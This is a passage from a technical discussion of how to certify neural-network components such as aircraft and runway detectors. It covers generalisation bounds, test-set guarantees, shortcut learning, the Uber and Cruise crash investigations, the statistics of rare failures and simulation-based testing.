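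Bias is the error from using a model too simple for the pattern, and variance is the error that arises because a different sample would have produced a different curve. More flexible models usually have less bias and more variance, so total error should fall at first and then rise as flexibility increases. EASA lists this trade-off among the main challenges for its guidance on machine learning.

Developers usually check for overfitting by evaluating the network on validation data as it trains. Durand and colleagues trained their runway detector for up to 90,000 steps but kept the version from around step 50,000, when the validation loss was lowest. They also added random blur, fog, rain and glare to the training images to keep the network from relying on details of particular photographs.

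### Networks that can memorise noise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* that the traditional account was incomplete. They took a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes and replaced the labels with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million weights still learned every label. It could only have memorised them, and it did no better than guessing on new images.

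When the labels were correct, the same network also reached 100 percent on the training images. It then classified about 86 percent of new images correctly without any measures against overfitting, and about 89 percent with them. Because the network could memorise pure noise and still generalise well from correct labels, its flexibility alone could not predict its performance on new data.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) described a pattern called double descent in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off*. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as the traditional account predicts. The error peaks when the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows further. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in modern image and language networks in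 *Deep Double Descent*, most clearly when some training labels were wrong.

For a simple linear model, the effect can be calculated exactly. Let the model have p weights and n training examples, with inputs drawn from independent normal distributions. If many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, take the set with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent also finds if it starts from zero. Noise in the training labels, with variance σ², then adds this much to the expected squared error on new data:

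σ² × p/(n − p − 1) if p is less than n − 1,

σ² × n/(p − n − 1) if p is greater than n + 1.

With 100 training examples, the formulas give:

| Weights | Error added by noise, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

A model with 100 weights can fit 100 examples exactly in only one way, and it often needs very large weights to reproduce the noise. With 1,000 weights, many exact fits are possible, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across all 1,000. However, the table leaves out bias: keeping the weights small also makes the model miss part of the real pattern, so a very large model is not necessarily better than a well-chosen small one.

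Theory now explains such linear cases well. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2020) shows when a model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict almost as well as possible. Roughly, the inputs must vary slightly in a great many directions that hardly affect the prediction, so that the model can absorb the noise in those directions.

Deep networks are harder to analyse. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that established theory also applies to them if one considers which solutions training favours, rather than every solution the network could represent. A flexible model biased towards simple solutions can fit noise, but it will fit a simple pattern when one exists. This makes good performance less surprising, but a certifier who needs to know how often a particular detector will miss an aircraft still needs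 results from tests on new data.

### What an untouched test set guarantees

A test set provides a guarantee that holds for any model, regardless of its size. Suppose that n test examples are independent samples of the conditions in operation, and that the developers have not used them in any way. Then, for any chosen δ between 0 and 1, the true error exceeds the measured error by more than

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

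with probability at most δ. For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, and dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00015. The square root is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. If the detector gets 5 percent of the images wrong, its developers can be 95 percent confident that its true error is below 6.2 percent.

The margin grows if developers test 1,000 versions on the same images and keep the best, because one of them may have been lucky. To keep the total risk at δ, the calculation allows each version only a thousandth of it:

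√(ln(1,000/δ) / 2n).

This comes to 2.2 percentage points. Even for a million versions it would be 2.9, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of versions.

That calculation assumes the developers chose all the versions before seeing any results. In practice, they usually look at one version's results and design the next to do better. After enough rounds, the test images have influenced the design almost as much as the training images have.

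Durand and colleagues propose that a separate certification team keep the test images and run each version of the detector on them. How much this helps depends on what the team reports back. If it replies only "fail" until a version passes, then before building their tenth version the developers learn only that the first nine failed the test. The margin has to allow for just ten versions, and with 10,000 images it is 1.6 points. If the team returns exact scores, the developers could respond in so many ways that this guarantee soon becomes useless. In the proposal, the team returns evaluation results and may describe the general characteristics of failures, but it withholds the images. That makes it harder to tailor a detector to the test set, though the simple formula no longer applies.

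A bigger problem is that the test images are not independent. Durand and colleagues' own test set contained 3,488 images, which would give a margin of 2.1 points if they were independent. But the images came from only nine flights, and images from one approach share a runway, weather and a camera lens. If each flight's error rate counts as a single sample, the margin is 41 points. The real uncertainty lies between these figures and depends on how much the images from each flight have in common. The researchers kept each landing sequence out of the test set if it had contributed to the development data. This prevents the model from being tested on landings used to develop it, but does not increase the number of flights.

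They also estimated the failure rate by sampling conditions such as distance and angle of approach in a simulator. In a demonstration that they deliberately stopped early, the estimate was 0.58 percent of approaches, well above their limit of 0.01 percent. As one remedy, they suggest using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it did better. Simulation requires fewer flights, but the estimate carries over to operation only if the simulated images look like real ones and the assumed mix of conditions is right.

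### Guarantees from the training data

A guarantee that needed no test set would let developers use all their data for training. Theorists have derived many such generalisation bounds, which limit the generalisation gap between a model's training error and its true error. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the full report of a research project known as MLEAP, gives their general form:

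gap ≤ √((complexity + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is now the number of training examples. The bounds differ mainly in how they measure complexity.

The oldest kind of bound uses the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of examples for which a family of models can produce every possible combination of labels. For deep networks, it grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers. The first layer of the aircraft detector alone has five million weights. Even if the VC dimension were only five million, 100,000 training images would give a bound of about √50, or 7. The error on new images would then be at most 700 percentage points higher than on the training images. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is true of any model. A VC bound has to hold for every network in the family, including one that has memorised random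 labels.

PAC-Bayes bounds (the first part stands for "probably approximately correct") consider what training actually produced. Before seeing the data, developers choose a probability distribution P over the possible weights. Training leads them to another distribution, Q. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n),

where both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q. The term KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. If the data have changed the distribution only a little, the network cannot have memorised much.

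A related bound depends on how far the network can be compressed. A file of b bits can describe at most 2ᵇ networks, so the calculation is the same as for choosing the best of 1,000 versions, where b is about ten. With 100,000 images, the developers could guarantee a gap of at most five points only if they could describe the whole network in about 700 bits. The detector's first layer alone takes up 160 million bits at the usual 32 bits per weight.

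For some networks, the bounds are tight enough to be informative. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained a network to sort handwritten digits into two groups and could guarantee an error of at most about 16 percent. The measured error was about 3 percent. For harder tasks, the guarantees are much weaker. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) could guarantee only an error of at most 93.5 percent on ImageNet. That is better than random guessing among its 1,000 classes, which would be wrong 99.9 percent of the time, but it is too weak for certification.

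Developers can get much tighter bounds by using part of the data to choose P and the rest to calculate the bound. But the second part is then used in much the same way as a test set.

### What MLEAP concluded

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran the two-year, EU-funded MLEAP project, partly to find out whether applicants could provide the bounds that EASA asks for. They tried several bounds on a small image-classification problem and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and reproducing the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables.

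In *MLEAP*, the project's May 2024 summary, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues report that bounds for moderately sized networks can be precise. They consider this a reason to be confident that a network will continue to behave as it did on the test data. For deep networks, the bounds were inconclusive. These findings are the consortium's and do not commit EASA.

The consortium also warns against relying too much on measures of complexity. On some measures based on the size of the weights, networks that score better generalise worse. The full report cites a comparison of more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks, in which some measures failed surprisingly. A developer could therefore choose a detector because it scores well for simplicity, and find that it performs worse in flight.

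Belkacem and colleagues recommend adding evidence from statistical tests, simulations, error analysis and conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that includes the correct one with a chosen probability. They also point out that 95 percent accuracy does not show how the errors are distributed, as with the detector that did badly only in low sun.

For large networks, the most useful guarantee still comes from held-out data, and it depends on whether those data represent operating conditions. MLEAP found almost no tools designed to check this. None of the methods it tried could separate even a few of the factors that make a dataset complete or representative, so all of them needed careful interpretation by experts. The check is difficult partly because developers would need to know the true mix of operating conditions to compare their data with it.

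### Memorising the sample

People use "overfitting" for several problems that need different remedies. In its original sense, it means that a network memorises its training examples and does badly on others. Testing the network on new examples from the same source reveals this immediately, as it did for the networks trained on random labels.

Memorisation can even be useful. Durand and colleagues recommend "healthy" overfitting, in which the detector is trained on every runway where the aircraft is expected to land, including diversion alternates. A company with a fixed list of airports can reasonably do this. But good results at those airports would be weak evidence of how the detector would perform in an emergency landing elsewhere, or on a familiar runway with new markings.

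Large pretrained models, which learn from a broad collection of data before developers adapt them to a task, seem to memorise little of each example when the collection is big enough. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. When the training data exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less about individual examples and relied more on general patterns. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derived bounds on the generalisation gap that become tighter as language models grow, provided the amount of data grows too.

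These results concern language models trained on far more data than any maker of aircraft detectors has. A large model adapted to 20,000 photographs of runways again has many more weights than training examples. Pretraining can still help, because the pretrained network may need only small changes. Lotfi and colleagues found that the guaranteed upper limit on error in a ten-class image task fell from about 58 percent to about 35 percent when they started from a network trained on ImageNet.

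### Wearing out the test set

Developers can also overfit to a test set by using it repeatedly to choose between models. Researchers had done this for years with popular image collections, so many suspected that the published results were too good. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran existing models on new test sets, which they built by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10, the collection that Zhang and colleagues had used, and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

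Repeated use was probably not the main cause of the drop. If researchers had tailored their newer models to the old images, those models should have lost most of their advantage on the new ones. Instead, the models kept nearly the same ranking, and each point gained on the old set went with a gain of more than one point on the new set. Recht and colleagues suspected that their new images were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced much of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the new images had been selected, and estimated that only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points studied remained unexplained.

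This is partly reassuring for certification, because years of reusing the test data did less harm than the theory allows. But a careful attempt to repeat the data collection changed the results by far more than the 1.2-point margin for 10,000 images. That margin accounts for chance in the choice of images, but not for small differences in how people collect them.

Pretraining on broader data made some models less sensitive to such differences. *Learning Transferable Visual Models from Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions. One version had the same accuracy on ImageNet as an older network, 76.2 percent. On Recht and colleagues' new images, the older network's accuracy fell to 64.3 percent and CLIP's to 70.1 percent.

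Large models make it harder to keep a test set untouched. Their training data come largely from the internet, where test questions and answers may also appear, and a developer who buys a pretrained model may be unable to check whether it was trained on them. Companies can also test several versions and choose which to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private versions on a popular chatbot ranking before it released Llama 4. To certify a pretrained detector, an applicant would need test images recorded after the model's training data had been fixed, and a record of every version tested on them.

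### Shortcuts that pass every test

A network can also learn a pattern that holds in all the collected data but fails in operation. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The network has not memorised anything, and even an untouched test set will not reveal the problem if it contains the same pattern.

*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH images. The study measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives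 1.

The network scored 0.931 on new patients from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on patients from a third, in Indiana. A separate network could identify which of the original sources an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time, and ranking patients only by where their X-ray had been taken would have scored 0.861.

Performance fell even more in networks meant to detect COVID-19. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another. The AUC fell from above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections to about 0.70 on images from other hospitals. The networks had relied partly on text markers at the edge of the image and on the position of patients' shoulders.

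The researchers could find these shortcuts because they had data from other hospitals where the patterns did not hold. The aircraft detector's developers might not have such data. Suppose they stage all their encounters with two company aircraft, and for safety always fly the second one higher than the one carrying the camera. The detector could learn to look for aircraft only against the sky. It would then pass every test on staged encounters, whether in Arizona or Norway, but miss an aircraft climbing from below against a background of trees. Collecting more images of the same kind would make the developers more confident without revealing the problem.

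If developers think of this, they can also record encounters from above. The National Academies recommend collecting such data for correlations that people can anticipate. For other correlations, they would like a guarantee that everything a network has learned has a causal basis, but methods for learning causal relationships often require controlled experiments that may be difficult to carry out. They list finding practical ways to prevent or at least detect shortcuts as an open research problem.

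Training larger models on more data has not stopped them from relying on shortcuts. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. One CLIP model recognised about 98 percent of polar bears on snow but only about 71 percent on grass. More recent systems have similar weaknesses. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on six sets of medical questions with images. The models often chose the right answer even after the researchers had removed the image it depended on, and trivial changes to a question could make them change their answer. High scores therefore still do not rule out shortcuts, and a model trained on billions of examples has had more patterns to pick up than anyone can list. These studies do not show,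 however, that larger models take more shortcuts than smaller ones.

### What this means for the four views

Networks with more weights than training examples do not necessarily overfit, so a certifier has no reason to reject a detector merely because it is large or has learned its training images perfectly. Shortcuts are a better reason to keep deep networks out of critical functions. Marcus's networks, trained only on even numbers, learned a rule that held for all their training data but failed outside it, and the X-ray networks did much the same with far more realistic data. Readable models would also learn such patterns, but a doctor who saw "shoulder position" among the reasons for a diagnosis could object.

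Learning assurance can use a test set to measure performance soundly, because the guarantee it gives holds for deep networks as well as simple ones. This requires an independent team to keep the test data, many separate flights rather than many frames, and a good argument that those flights represent operation. That argument is the weakest part, because MLEAP found no reliable way to check it. EASA could ask for a bound calculated from the training data for a small network, but it would learn little from such a bound for a modern image detector.

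Containment depends less on generalisation as long as the monitor measures the danger directly. A ground-collision monitor works equally well whether or not the network has learned a shortcut. A monitor that is itself a trained network may share the shortcut, particularly if both networks learned from the same images. The safety nets for ACAS X do not depend on generalisation at all, but they do not work for photographs.

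Those who rely on scale can point to smaller drops in performance on new images and less memorisation per example. A fleet's record also comes from actual operation, so nobody has to show that it resembles real conditions. But a shortcut the model has learned could work in every current city and still fail in a new one.

A trial with the aircraft detector could test these claims. While the detector only marks aircraft for a pilot, its makers could publish in advance the miss rate they expect in each kind of condition, with a margin based on the number of separate flights. They would then fly it in regions, seasons and aircraft not represented in its data, and use radar or radio position reports to find the aircraft it missed. They should also stage encounters in which likely shortcuts would fail, such as the same glider against sky, snow and forest. If several detectors from different companies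 stayed within their published margins, authorities would have good reason to trust learning assurance for functions at that level. If only detectors built on large pretrained models did so, the case for scale would be stronger. Repeated large misses in unfamiliar regions would support those who oppose letting such detectors control aircraft.

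## How much evidence rare dangerous situations require

An aircraft detector could stay within its published miss rate and still be dangerous, because failures in a situation that arises on one flight in 100,000 hardly affect the average. Such situations are scarce in the training data, so training does little to improve how the network handles them. They are also scarce in the test data, so the failures stay hidden.

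Suppose 20 of the detector's 100,000 training images show a glider against snow in low sun. If q is their share of the data, the training loss is

L = (1 − q) × L_common + q × L_rare,

with q = 0.0002. If the two losses start out equal, halving the loss on these gliders lowers the total no more than trimming 0.01 percent off the loss on everything else. As Abrecht and colleagues point out, standard loss functions count every example equally, while safety engineers multiply how often a situation occurs by how severe the harm would be. Developers can correct for this by giving dangerous examples more weight or by repeating them. But a network that trains on the same 20 photographs hundreds of times may learn only those photographs.

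A test set of 10,000 images collected in the same way would contain about two of these gliders, and missing both would add 0.02 percentage points to the error. If only one image in 100,000 showed the situation, the test set would have a 90 percent chance of containing no examples. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named this problem the "curse of rarity" in a 2024 article in *Nature Communications*. They argue that dangerous events are rare and scattered across a huge variety of traffic scenes, so more ordinary driving data adds little information about them.

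### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software had registered.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
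| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and roughly 110 metres away when its radar first detected her. Even with Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, the car could have stopped in about 40 metres. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating a person steadily crossing the road as something that had just appeared. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software never classified her as a pedestrian,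 because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was too close to stop within its braking limits. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid violent braking for false alarms. Uber relied on the operator in such emergencies, but she was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The Volvo's own automatic braking was off, as it always was when Uber's software controlled the car.

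Uber's earlier crash record gave little sign of the danger. In the 18 months before the crash, its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. The test car had hit something in only two, a bent post in one and a parked car in the other.

More training images might have made the classification more consistent, but people had written the rules that discarded the record of the pedestrian's movement and delayed braking. The crash is therefore evidence more about rare situations than about neural networks. Uber later changed both rules, replayed the recorded sensor data through its new software, and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The replay shows that Uber had fixed this failure, but it can't show how many others remained.

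### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two investigations that Cruise (2024) made public, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent.

The robotaxi's software tracked the pedestrian correctly as she walked across its lane and stopped in the Nissan's. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and the software soon lost steady track of her. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds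 before the second impact. The software last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before that impact, and ordered braking at 0.25 seconds before it because something was occupying the road ahead. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

The car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact made the car pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong. The car stopped after 1.78 seconds, moved off again a twentieth of a second later, and dragged her about 20 feet. A side camera showed her legs throughout. The car finally stopped because her body had made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's own movement. Koopman says it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

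Exponent, which Cruise had hired, concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman objects that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane. Exponent's own calculation supports this, but only if the software had needed no time to react. The dragging is harder to excuse, and Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would not have driven on without checking.

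Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian through such an impact. Pulling over was itself a safety measure, meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. Such a fallback takes over after something has gone wrong, so it often has to work in situations its designers have rarely seen. Bauranov (2026) recounts in *Crash Course for Robotaxis* that Cruise then left the dragging out of its crash report and lost its permit, and that General Motors eventually closed the company.

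### Known and unknown scenarios

Neither investigation found a sensor or computer that had broken down. Such cases fall under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. In the standard's causal chain, as Abrecht and colleagues describe it, a triggering condition, such as an unfamiliar stop sign, exposes a weakness in a component, such as a network never trained on similar signs. The component then gives a wrong output, which may make the vehicle behave dangerously. But if the network mistakes the new sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops and nobody is in danger.

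The standard also sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely:

| | Safe behaviour | Dangerous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Known scenario** | Confirm by testing | Improve the design or restrict where the system operates |
| **Unknown scenario** | Nothing to correct | Search for such scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |

An unknown scenario can be ordinary. Tempe had put up signs at the crash site telling people not to cross, so the city evidently expected some to try, but Uber's design did not account for them. New scenarios also keep appearing. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters. Many older datasets lack them, so a network trained on those datasets would tend to label scooter riders as pedestrians. ISO 21448 therefore requires manufacturers to keep monitoring vehicles on the road.

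The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next dangerous incident will be of a kind developers have not yet seen. This is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If a fleet has recorded 2,000 dangerous incidents and 40 kinds have occurred only once, the next incident has about a 2 percent chance of being of a new kind. But the estimate depends on how finely engineers divide incidents into kinds, and the method assumes that conditions stay the same. It also doesn't estimate how harmful the new incidents will be.

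### The rule of three

Failures can stay hidden through a great deal of successful testing. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

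p ≈ 3/n.

If an event has not occurred in n miles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Before October 2023, Cruise had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. By this rule, that record could not exclude a rate as high as one injury every 1.7 million miles.

For the level A target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to accumulate that many. Two papers from 1993 argued that, in general, nobody can demonstrate such rates by testing. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed this for life-critical software. They added that running several separately written versions does not solve the problem, because showing that the versions fail independently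 would take just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a successful test implies about the future. If every failure rate seems equally likely at the outset, then after t hours without a failure the probability of surviving another s hours is

t/(t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure.

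The targets for cars are less strict but still require a lot of driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, compared self-driving cars with the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's fleet has driven close to 275 million miles, but with many versions of its software, and the calculation assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change.

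Showing that a car is somewhat better than human drivers takes much more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure for a 20 percent improvement as five billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 55 deaths over that distance and the better car about 44, a difference barely large enough to distinguish from chance. The paper criticises RAND, the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for records with between zero and ten fatal crashes. Even with a more accurate method, more driving is still needed. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot show that these cars are safe before people start using them.

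### Evidence from before the test

The rule of three leaves out everything known about a system before testing begins. In December 2025, a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* criticised Kalra and Paddock for this, arguing that any developer would take many precautions that justify some confidence in the vehicle. He and his colleagues calculate how much test driving adds to that confidence.

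A simplified calculation shows why this can help. Suppose reviewers are 90 percent sure that a system fails at most once in a billion hours. If they are wrong, it has a serious flaw and fails at least once in ten million hours. The odds that it is sound start at 9 to 1, and after t hours without a failure they are at least

9 × exp((10⁻⁷ − 10⁻⁹) × t).

They reach 19 to 1, or 95 percent, after about 7.5 million hours, compared with three billion under the rule of three.

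Most of the reduction in required testing comes from assuming that the system is either sound or much worse. If a flawed system might fail as rarely as once in 100 million hours, the required testing rises to about 83 million hours. If its failure rate might be only slightly above the target, testing can hardly distinguish it from a sound system.

The reviewers must also justify their initial 90 percent confidence. If developers have checked a collision-avoidance network against every entry in a table, the reviewers have strong evidence that it reproduces the table. For an aircraft detector, the confidence would have to come from learning assurance, but nobody knows how often detectors that complete that process have serious flaws. Critics of deep networks can reasonably refuse to start at 90 percent, and the reviewers cannot use the calculation to refute them.

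### Making failures common in simulation

Developers can also make dangerous situations more frequent in a test and then correct for having done so. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a glider against snow, but a simulator includes one in half its runs. Each failure with such a glider should then count for only 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of an ordinary failure. In general, let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real operation and Q(x) its probability in the simulator. Importance sampling estimates the real failure rate from n simulated runs as

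p̂ = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where F(x) is 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 if it does not. The estimate is right on average as long as the simulator can produce every scenario in which the system would fail.

Take a system that fails once in a million scenarios. If developers draw scenarios at their natural frequency, the relative error of their estimate is

√((1 − p)/(np)),

so an error of 10 percent requires about 100 million runs. Now suppose that a well-chosen sampler makes the system fail in one run out of ten, and that every failure carries the same weight, 0.00001. The same formula with 0.1 in place of p gives only 900 runs. About 90 of them would fail, and 90 × 0.00001/900 gives back the correct rate of one in a million. In practice the weights vary, so developers need more runs than this.

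A good sampler is hard to find because developers do not know beforehand where the system fails. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues trained the simulated cars around a self-driving car to find manoeuvres that might make it crash. Dangerous moments were so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning made little progress, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They tested a real car among simulated traffic on a highway track and an urban track, and estimated its crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have allowed.

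That is a large gain, but the dangers came from the movements of other vehicles. The physical car's cameras could not see the simulated traffic, so the experiment tested how the car drove, not whether it could recognise its surroundings. An aircraft detector would need images of rare scenes as well as a list of manoeuvres.

### Failures that the simulator leaves out

A simulator in which pedestrians crossed only at crosswalks could have run a billion scenarios without revealing the failure in Tempe. Importance sampling makes such omissions easy to overlook. If half of a system's failures involve a dirty lens and the simulator has only clean ones, the estimated failure rate will settle at half the true rate, with a misleadingly small error margin. The National Academies acknowledge that designers find it hard to anticipate how new conditions will arise in a system's surroundings.

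Developers also need to know how often each scenario occurs. If gliders appear against snow twice as often as developers assumed, failures from that cause will be twice as frequent as estimated. An attacker can also make a rare scenario common, for example by placing an unfamiliar object in front of a car. Pavlitska and colleagues rate this risk as high even though such objects are rare in ordinary traffic.

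Generative world models might extend what a simulator can represent. These networks learn from video and sensor recordings to produce new scenes that respond to a car's actions. In 2025, the British company Wayve presented GAIA-2, which generates matching video for several cameras and lets engineers set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users. The same year, Nvidia's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* reported that adding generated driving videos to the training data improved the detection of lanes and objects. In February 2026, Waymo described a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces camera and laser data, and Waymo has used it to create scenes its cars have hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

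With such a model, engineers no longer have to build every object by hand, and a short description may be enough to create a scene. This weakens the objection that simulators contain only what someone has programmed. But someone still has to ask for the elephant or find a way to search the model for scenes in which the car fails. If engineers let the model generate scenes at their natural frequency, dangerous ones will be as rare as they are on the road. A convincing video of an elephant also does not show how often elephants appear, so it cannot be used to estimate P(x). And the model may be least accurate in the scenes that matter most. Few recordings show a person trapped under a car, so engineers have little to check a generated scene against.

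### Comparing simulated and real failure rates

Developers could test these methods on failures that are rare but frequent enough to count, such as robotaxis passing stopped school buses or entering closed lanes. Before releasing new software, they would publish the failure rate they expect from simulation. If they predicted one failure per million miles, they should see about 4 to 17 failures in the next ten million miles. A count of 30 would show that the simulator lacked something important or that its assumed frequencies were wrong.

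Outside investigators could also check, after every serious incident, whether the simulator had already produced that kind of scenario and whether the software had failed in it. If the simulator had nearly always produced it, authorities could give simulated evidence much more weight. If a steady share of incidents involved kinds of scenarios the simulator had not produced, that would strengthen the case for independent safeguards, or for keeping networks out of the function. To test world models, researchers could hold back real recordings of rare scenes, generate matching scenes, and compare how often a detector fails on the real and generated versions.

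These comparisons would not establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours, because such failures are too rare to count on the road. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that acceptance depends on whether a system shifts risk from one group of people to another or drives in ways that would be negligent for a human driver, as well as on its average rate of failure.

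## Can a system recognise an unfamiliar input?

Developers cannot foresee every rare situation, but an unforeseen one is less dangerous if the system recognises that an input is unlike its training data and warns the crew in time. Researchers call recognising such inputs out-of-distribution detection. Most methods examine the network's own outputs or internal calculations, although it was trained only to tell known classes apart.

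### Confident scores for unknown objects

Suppose the aircraft detector also labels each aircraft as an airliner, a glider or a helicopter. Its last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into scores:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

The scores add to 1 over the known classes, so the network cannot output "none of these". If a hot-air balloon produces logits of 6 for airliner, 2 for glider and 1 for helicopter, the score for airliner is 0.98. Logits of 1, −3 and −4 would give the same score, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. A high score therefore shows only that the balloon looks more like an airliner than like a glider or a helicopter.

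A network is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that predictions scored 0.9 are correct about 90 percent of the time. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unseen data. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same constant. Dividing by 2 would lower the balloon's score from 0.98 to 0.82. But developers choose the constant using images of known classes, so the corrected scores may still be wrong for balloons.

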